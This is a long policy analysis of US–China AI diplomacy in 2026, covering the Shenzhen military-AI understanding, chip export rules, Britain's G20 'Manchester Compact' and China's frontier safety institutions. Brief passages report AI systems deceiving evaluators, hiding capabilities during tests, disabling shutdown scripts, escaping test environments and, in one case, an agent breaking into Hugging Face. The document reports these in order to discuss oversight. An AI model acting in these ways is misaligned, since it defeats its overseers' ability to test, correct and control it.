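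The channel would help less if criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals. The developer could not see how the criminals were using their copy, so Beijing would not know to send a warning. The Americans would make contact first, to ask for information or help. Bessent has described a channel for warnings about a country's own models, and it is unclear whether the two governments could also use it for such requests.

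### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next leaders' summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

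Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the meeting was friendly, with a brief hug and some hand-holding, but that the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version would cover even a program that chooses routes for supply trucks, while the others would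 let armed forces automate a great deal below the level of a major operation.

China's official account does not confirm any of these. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military uses. It does not contradict Bessent either, since control over AI in general would include military AI. But China published the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, so its silence this time is a reason for caution. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

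It is also doubtful that the separate dialogue session promised for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks afterward mention a session. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the next exchange, though nothing public suggests that their conversation included the technical discussion of testing that Bessent had expected.

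### Earlier texts on military AI

Many governments had already tried to define the human role in military AI. The table compares their texts with the two bilateral understandings. The 2019 principles came from members of the UN convention restricting certain conventional weapons. The texts from The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña came from a series of military AI summits that the Netherlands started. None of these texts is legally binding.

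| Text | United States | China | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons |
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI |
| American declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Yes | No | Senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and operators can switch off a system that misbehaves |
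| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | Appropriate human involvement in military AI, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | Humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Yes | Not confirmed | Humans are involved in military decisions, and AI is not autonomous in major actions |

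"Responsibility", "control" and "involvement" are different demands. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target, because responsibility only means that somebody answers for the result. Control means that a person can direct the system and stop it. Involvement is the vaguest term, since even an officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes counts as involved.

Bessent's version is therefore weak where it requires only human involvement, but its ban on autonomy in major actions would go further than anything China had accepted for conventional weapons. The ban would also be the first such agreement between the two countries, whose armed forces have the most advanced AI. Its value depends on what counts as a major action and on whether China believes it has agreed.

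China's record suggests that it might accept the substance. It did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, but two months later it agreed with Biden on much the same point as the blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit supported its declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them, so a bilateral text may now be the more realistic way to bind the two governments.

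### The chip restrictions of the same week

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department filed a new rule to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. American controls already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on those chips in another country's data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to prevent this.

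According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will divert them, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. The rule also tightens checks on chipmaking.

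It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's department wrote it with the National Security Council, so the official who leads the AI talks with China is also partly responsible for the restrictions China objects to. This could be useful if the two governments ever want to negotiate over chips and safety together. For now, Bessent has kept the two issues separate. In the CNBC interview, he said that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

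He added that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own.

China did not cancel the summit over the rule, and it had also attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after the restrictions of October 2023. It seems willing to discuss AI risks while the chip dispute continues. The restrictions may still limit what Chinese officials will share, because information about how China tests its best models could also help the US government judge how well its chip controls are working.

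The rule also affects countries outside the dispute. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, but its data centers face new license requirements. The rule also covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which had signed the WAICO agreement in July, but the published reason for including them is diversion, not their membership.

### What remained for Miami

Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami, opening on 14 December. They were reportedly expected to talk mostly about trade. They still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a tariff truce that they had extended in September by only two months. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

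The two governments could use the G20 summit in Miami to set a date for the overdue AI dialogue session, name the offices that would run the AI incident channel, or publish a joint statement on AI in military decisions. None of these steps would require either side to give up chips or models. Neither government had promised any of them by early December. Britain, the next G20 president, hoped to help the two countries reach a wider agreement.

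## September to December 2026: Britain's plan for an agreement through the G20

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the group, on keeping humans in control of AI. He calls it the Manchester Compact, after the city where the leaders will meet. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the compact is still a proposal and that other governments have yet to support it.

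The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for 85% of the world's economic output and two-thirds of its population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain will not have to defend inviting China, as it had to before Bletchley, because China is already a member, along with the United States, India, Brazil and Russia. The host still has some influence over who attends. In November 2025, for example, President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami.

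A G20 text needs the agreement of every member, whereas a declaration in the Bletchley series can go ahead without the governments that dislike it. When G20 finance ministers met in North Carolina on 31 August and 1 September 2026, China objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The text from the meeting (G20, 2026) was a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a statement agreed by all members.

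The G20 also has no permanent secretariat. Each president organizes a year of meetings, writes most of the drafts and then hands over to the next, which in 2028 should be South Korea. If the leaders in Manchester promised to report on their progress, someone other than Britain would have to collect the reports.

### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The G20 adopted its AI principles in 2019 and has returned to the subject under several presidencies. Under Brazil's, ministers meeting in Maceió issued a G20 (2024) declaration that covered AI for inclusive sustainable development. South Africa ran a task force on AI, and the G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025) from Cape Town called for all nations to participate meaningfully in shaping the technology.

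The United States, as G20 president in 2026, made growth the main subject. The Commerce Department and the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios directs, hosted a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. The ministers agreed on a six-part statement covering innovation policy, public services, training, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

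The most important sentence for Britain comes at the end of the G20 statement's opening paragraph. The ministers want each government to write its own rules and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though they leave room for "engagement in international discussions". The statement is not legally binding, but a member could still use it politically to oppose an international regulator, or foreign inspectors with a right to enter a laboratory. An agreement in which each government promised to make its own rules would be much easier to reconcile with the statement.

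The ministers also adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which cover regulation in more detail. The principles say that governments should apply their existing rules for each sector and write new ones only to fill gaps. Governments should also consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning what people lose when a useful product is adopted late or not at all. The principles also say that international cooperation should be voluntary.

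Neither document mentions frontier models, serious AI incidents or human control, but Britain could build on parts of them. No hospital or banking regulator is responsible for a model that helps build its own successor, so this looks like the kind of gap for which the ministers would accept new rules. The ministers also encouraged work on the science of measuring AI, which is the main work of the network of safety institutes, and acknowledged the G20's 2019 principles, which cover safety and accountability.

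China joined the consensus although the statement does not mention the United Nations. Yicai reported that China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, had supported the UN at the meeting as the main channel for setting standards. This is somewhat encouraging for Britain, because it suggests that China will accept a G20 text on AI that leaves out the UN, at least when the text requires little of China.

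### From the UN speech to the November warning

Burnham announced his plan in New York in September, just before addressing the UN General Assembly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays his comments to reporters from Politico. He said warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, but he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and intended to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

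Some people in British politics wanted more than the Compact, including Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations rather than treaties, and Burnham has not said that the Compact would be legally binding.

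The government gave little detail for two months. Its 23 September announcement of the Manchester summit emphasized economic stability and did not mention AI. In November Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether Britain's G20 priorities would include the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that AI would be at the heart of the presidency, but did not commit to including any of the three. He promised that full details would follow the Miami summit, as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

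Three days later, the government released a much more specific warning from its own experts. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's director and research director, had written to Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their view that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how far companies had automated their research, they noted that OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

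Burnham set out the Compact that afternoon to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

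### What the four guardrails would require

Burnham wants governments to agree on four "guardrails". His office describes each in one sentence and does not explain how anyone would verify it. The table therefore gives plausible requirements, not British proposals.

| Guardrail | What a state might have to do | How others might tell |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight: AI does what people want, and they can notice and step in when it goes wrong | Require developers to monitor their most capable models, keep a tested way of stopping them, and have people approve important steps when AI builds new AI | Read the law, inspect records of shutdown tests and ask a foreign institute to repeat them |
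| Disclosure: developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and warn affected countries | Compare the official reports with incidents that victims or researchers found themselves |
| Independent checks: outside experts can examine how developers manage risks | Give qualified outsiders access to models and safety records, preferably before release | Read the experts' methods and findings, and test the same model again |
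| Beneficial use: AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Fund useful applications and require protection against theft and misuse | Count the spending, and investigate how attackers obtained the models they used |

The letter from Britain's own institute shows the difficulty with human oversight. If no known method makes a model behave reliably, a government can promise that its developers will follow certain procedures, but not that the procedures will work. Tests may not show whether a model is reliable either, since the UN's scientific panel found that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and hide what they can do. The riskiest work, in which AI agents help design the next model, happens in companies' data centers, where a foreign government could see very little without the company's help.

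The burden would also be very uneven. Argentina or Saudi Arabia could agree to human oversight with almost no effort, because neither has companies building frontier models. The United States and China would have to do most of the work, and each would want to know that the other was doing the same.

Disclosure is probably the easiest place to start. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those that fail to comply. A similar duty could apply to AI developers when a model escapes their control. Other countries would still struggle to tell whether a government that reports nothing has had no incidents or has hidden them. If the G20 agreed on what counts as a serious incident, the United States and China could use the same definition for their planned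 incident channel, which had no public threshold by early December.

The American government could argue that it already complies on independent checks, because six American companies accepted outside audits in the White House Accord in September. Other governments would want to know who chose the auditors and whether they could read the findings. China's open-weight models are simpler to check, at least after release, because anyone can download and test them. Checking its unreleased models would require the developers' cooperation, and Chinese officials may not want a close American ally to learn how capable those models are. The network of safety institutes could supply common methods, but only eight of the G20's 21 members helped to found it, and China, India and Brazil did not.

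The last guardrail, keeping AI away from bad actors, is the vaguest and could cause the most trouble. It is hard to combine with open-weight models, because their developers cannot choose who downloads them. In Chapel Hill, Jiang described openness as inherent in the development of AI and an effective way to narrow the divide between countries. China might well refuse if Britain asked for limits on open release. If Britain avoided the subject, criminals could keep using the models they can already download, and the guardrail would mainly cover models that companies keep on their own servers.

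### Britain's claim to be an honest broker

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the European Union, the United States and China. He argued that these relationships and Britain's expertise could make it an "honest broker". There is some support for this, as Britain invited China to Bletchley in 2023 despite objections at home, and both China and the United States supported the declaration.

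The AI Security Institute is Britain's best qualification for seeking an agreement through the G20. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Few G20 governments could have done the same work. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. The latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much is for testing.

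But a broker needs both sides' trust, and Britain is much closer to the United States than to China. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, whose members want to depend less on Chinese suppliers, and it coordinates a network that has not admitted China. The institute's knowledge of the best models also depends on American companies and, as has been clear since the June order against Anthropic, on the American government's permission. China can reasonably ask whether Britain would press Washington as hard as it pressed Beijing.

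Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China take part. Two months earlier, the think tank's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had encouraged Britain to help middle powers cooperate, meaning countries with some influence over AI but far less than the United States and China.

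Burnham could do both. If the G20 could not agree, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada could still adopt the same definition of an incident and require reports from any developer selling in their markets. Few companies would want to lose all those customers. But the middle powers could not use this approach to control a model that a developer used only internally, and the institute's warning about self-improvement applies most to such models.

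### International principles before a British law

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the cyber security bill, which lets ministers add requirements, did not fully deal with AI's wider risks. The government has not set a date for a separate AI law.

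In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive legislation with duties that matched the risks of each system, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. In its reply of 20 November, the government emphasized the role of existing specialist regulators.

One argument for waiting is that most frontier developers are based abroad, and a British law that differed from everyone else's might lead some to release their models in Britain late or not at all. Basing the law on principles that the United States had accepted would make that less likely.

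The committee's position still seems stronger on disclosure and independent checks. Burnham is asking other governments to make developers report incidents and accept outside checks, while his own institute relies on companies' cooperation. A short British law on those two points would show other governments how such rules work. It would also fit the Chapel Hill statement, in which the G20's ministers asked members to develop their own policies.

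### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China appears to have taken a public position on the Compact by early December. Around the time of Burnham's announcement, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the British chancellor, John Healey, discussed Britain's plans for its G20 presidency, but EconoTimes's report of the discussion does not mention AI.

Both governments have used language close to the first guardrail. Bessent spoke in November of keeping human judgment in command, and Xi Jinping said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. Britain can probably secure a sentence on that principle.

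Agreement on how to apply the principle will be harder. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". Burnham noted, however, that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks. China wants the UN to lead and is unlikely to accept a testing system that Britain and the United States designed without Chinese involvement. Britain's best chance may be a text that lets each government write and enforce its own rules, mentions the UN's work and uses test methods that Chinese experts have helped to develop.

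### The timetable to Manchester

Other forums will discuss AI in 2027 before the G20 leaders meet, so Britain will have several opportunities to try out its wording.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the Miami summit | The AI Security Institute publishes proposed international standards for discussion |
| 14 December 2026 | G20 leaders begin their summit in Miami |
| After Miami | Britain publishes its full priorities for the G20 |
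| May 2027 | The UN holds its second dialogue on AI governance, in New York |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland hosts the next AI summit, in Geneva |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders meet at the Manchester Central Convention Centre |

Burnham has already said that waiting until the Manchester summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He told MPs that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards before then. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about tenfold during the twelve-month wait.

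G20 ministers can agree on some matters before the leaders meet, as they did with the AI principles in 2019. British ministers could try the same approach earlier in 2027 with a common definition of a serious incident, and leave human oversight and open-weight models for the longer negotiation.

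## Whether China can take part in frontier AI safety work

China already takes part in some international work on frontier AI. It supported the Bletchley Declaration, agreed to set up an incident channel with the United States, and nominated an adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But the report's advisers gave only technical feedback, according to Bengio (2026), and China does not take part in the safety institutes' joint tests. Under Britain's plan for the G20, China would be expected to do more, including providing incident reports and accepting outside checks on its developers.

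### The case for including China

The case has three premises:

1. Chinese developers build models close to the frontier.
2. Those models can harm people in other countries.
3. Rules that left China out would not cover its models, and would put the developers who followed them at a disadvantage.

Supporters conclude that governments have to work with China on the most serious risks. In China, they include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In the United States, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a misused model could do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer was in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The Republican senator James Lankford told Semafor that he wanted talks to produce "some kind of international agreement". Dario Amodei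 of Anthropic argued in September that stricter regulation would require China's cooperation.

The first premise is mostly right, though estimates of the gap depend on what is measured. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which used a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. The best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Huxiu calls this a gap of 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The scores imply that the American model would win about 55% of direct comparisons. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

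Before the May summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was eight months behind the United States. At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would more than quadruple in that time. Still, if McGuire's estimate held, a Chinese developer would match Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, around the end of 2026. Defenders would have had time to repair some of their software by then, but criminals could use the Chinese model to attack the rest.

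Good evidence supports the second premise, and some of it concerns American systems. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 a US military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Xiao writes that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during testing, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reportedly helped to contain it.

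The third premise is weaker. The gap in coverage is real, especially for open-weight models, but the disadvantage to other developers depends on how burdensome the rules are, and China has rules of its own. The premises show that other governments need some way of working with China, but not that China has to join every group that tests models.

### The objections and the replies

#### Losing sensitive knowledge

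Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, accuses China of an aggressive campaign to steal American AI technology. He cites chip smuggling and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival model.

People who favor talks mostly accept the danger and want to limit what each side shares. Singer would let experts compare how they organize red teams, the groups that attack a model to find its flaws, but not reveal either the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of subjects like biology. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Distillation is a poor argument against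 talks because it requires access to a company's model rather than its safety experts.

#### Using talks to ease export controls or catch up

McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs, and notes that China complained in Geneva in 2024 about chip controls. He would accept a dialogue limited to safety if the United States tightened its controls at the same time. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and expects China to negotiate seriously only once it feels far behind.

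Singer also rejects any deal that would trade chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. The United States showed in November that it could tighten controls and hold a summit in the same week. But Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, because technical cooperation needs some confidence. If China felt cornered, it might also hide more about its best models, which would make McGuire's eventual agreement harder to check.

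#### Promises nobody can verify

McGuire says an agreement limiting AI would be impossible to verify, that China would probably not keep it, and that China's record on arms control is poor. James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, also doubts that arms control is the right model. He told the Brookings event covered by China Daily that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

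Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a way around the problem that he calls working in parallel. Each government takes the precautions it thinks sensible for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. Neither makes its precautions conditional on the other's, so neither loses much if the other cheats. This approach is convincing for research on testing, but it does not help with limits on development, where a government that holds back could lose a great deal to one that does not.

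#### Giving legitimacy to state control of information

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political control as well as technical reliability. SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for human control of AI.

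The objection is strongest against joint standards that cover everything China calls safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese institutions test models both for outputs that could damage the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Other governments could share the chemical tests without accepting the political ones.

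Chinese experts have their own conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University does not want security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao adds that researchers need to be able to attend technical meetings without worrying about trouble traveling afterward.

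### What Chinese rules require on severe risks

China's binding rules mostly concern content. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess the safety of their services, but Singer and colleagues found that these assessments focused mainly on politically sensitive material. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the main clearance for generative AI services. A developer can therefore face serious scrutiny before a release without having to show that its model would refuse to help with a biological weapon.

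The regulator deals with severe risks through guidance, which the standards committee TC260 updates every year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a way to keep the regulator's influence without rushing out new binding laws. The 2025 version covered misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulation.

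The latest version of TC260's AI safety framework appeared on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It is much more specific about frontier AI than the declarations from the Paris and New Delhi summits. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or take permissions nobody gave them. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for monitoring for AI that improves itself faster than humans can foresee or control, and for research into common principles on catastrophic risks.

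The same document makes innovation its first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese delegation that brought this framework to a safety meeting could therefore raise American chip controls as a safety issue under Beijing's definition.

Other official texts suggest that loss of control is not yet the main worry. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and began with threats to political security, such as a fake video of a senior leader that might cause unrest. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The government wants more than 90%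 adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

Chinese officials clearly know about the risks that worry Britain's AI Security Institute, but they have not made testing for them a legal requirement. American federal policy has a similar weakness, since President Trump's June executive order lets developers decide whether to give the government early access to their most capable models.

### What Chinese companies publish

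Chinese companies publish less about severe risks than the leading American ones. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not release the results, according to SCSP. SCSP attributes this to developers in China having more to fear from breaking content rules than from a catastrophe that may never happen.

Chinese AI developers have taken some steps on safety. Several companies have signed a domestic safety pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Kimi had curbed help with offensive hacking, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for caution and "red lines" that a model should not cross. According to Singer, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark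 said the laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to Anthropic's.

Organisations in China other than the developers also test models. Concordia AI's monitoring project covers 15 American and Chinese developers and looks at hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that no independent body verifies them. According to ChinAI, the state-backed research academy CAICT runs voluntary assessments that companies can register for.

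American practice is more useful as a goal than as a model to copy, because it still has gaps. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, but found that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

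The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders called it China's version of an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who warns publicly that AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

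Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and concluded that the association mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models, though several members do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

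CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, but that does not disqualify it from working with other institutes. Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organizations, and both were founding members of the international network. Authority is the bigger problem. An institute that agrees to share test results must be able to get them from companies, and CnAISDA has not shown that it can. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap, in which the people who understand frontier models are not the people who can make decisions. The foreign ministry, for example, can negotiate but cannot give orders to the regulator, the industry ministry or the army.

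The American side has the same difficulty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot block them. In April, the White House removed the center's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, which would make direct cooperation with that member awkward.

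CnAISDA could already receive invitations, choose experts and pass on findings. For a joint test, other institutes would do better to work with CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which have staff who run such tests.

### What unofficial contact has achieved

Scientists have gone further than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track-two series that Yao helps to convene, began near Oxford in October 2023, where Chinese and Western researchers called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. Further meetings followed in Venice and Shanghai.

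The participants were already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American officials think. But some of them have influence. Yao and Xue later helped to build CnAISDA, and TC260's 2026 framework covers deception, self-improvement and autonomous cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues think safety ideas can spread this way between political systems without a treaty.

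The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also identified work that competitors would benefit from sharing. Research priorities are easier to agree on than prohibitions, but joint tests require a common research agenda first.

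*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compares the types of risk and methods of governance discussed in more than 40 American and Chinese government and corporate texts, analyzed in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap on subjects such as transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Diplomats could begin with these subjects without arguing over words, but the subjects are much broader than frontier risk, and a government can mention a concern without being willing to act on it.

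According to China Media Project, Singer compared the Chinese industry pledge with Western companies' promises and found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards. The comparison covers only what companies promised, not what they did.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI is the most suitable for cooperation.

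### Which subjects would reveal least

The same approach works for official cooperation. The table compares five possible subjects.

| Subject | What a government would reveal | Whether others could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That a developer lost control of a model, and how the model got in | Partly. A recipient can compare warnings with attacks on its own systems, but cannot count incidents that stayed secret. |
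| Testing methods | How its experts look for dangers, though not necessarily what they found | Yes, for open-weight models, because both sides can run the same test. Not for unreleased models. |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state groups | Which abilities it fears most, and where safeguards fail | Partly. Outsiders can attack the safeguards of a released model, but cannot see how a company screens its customers. |
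| Model security | How developers protect trained parameters, and the weak points | Hardly. An inspection would itself reveal the defenses. |
| Limits on development | Training plans, and how much computing power it has and where | Only with intrusive inspections, and perhaps not even then. |

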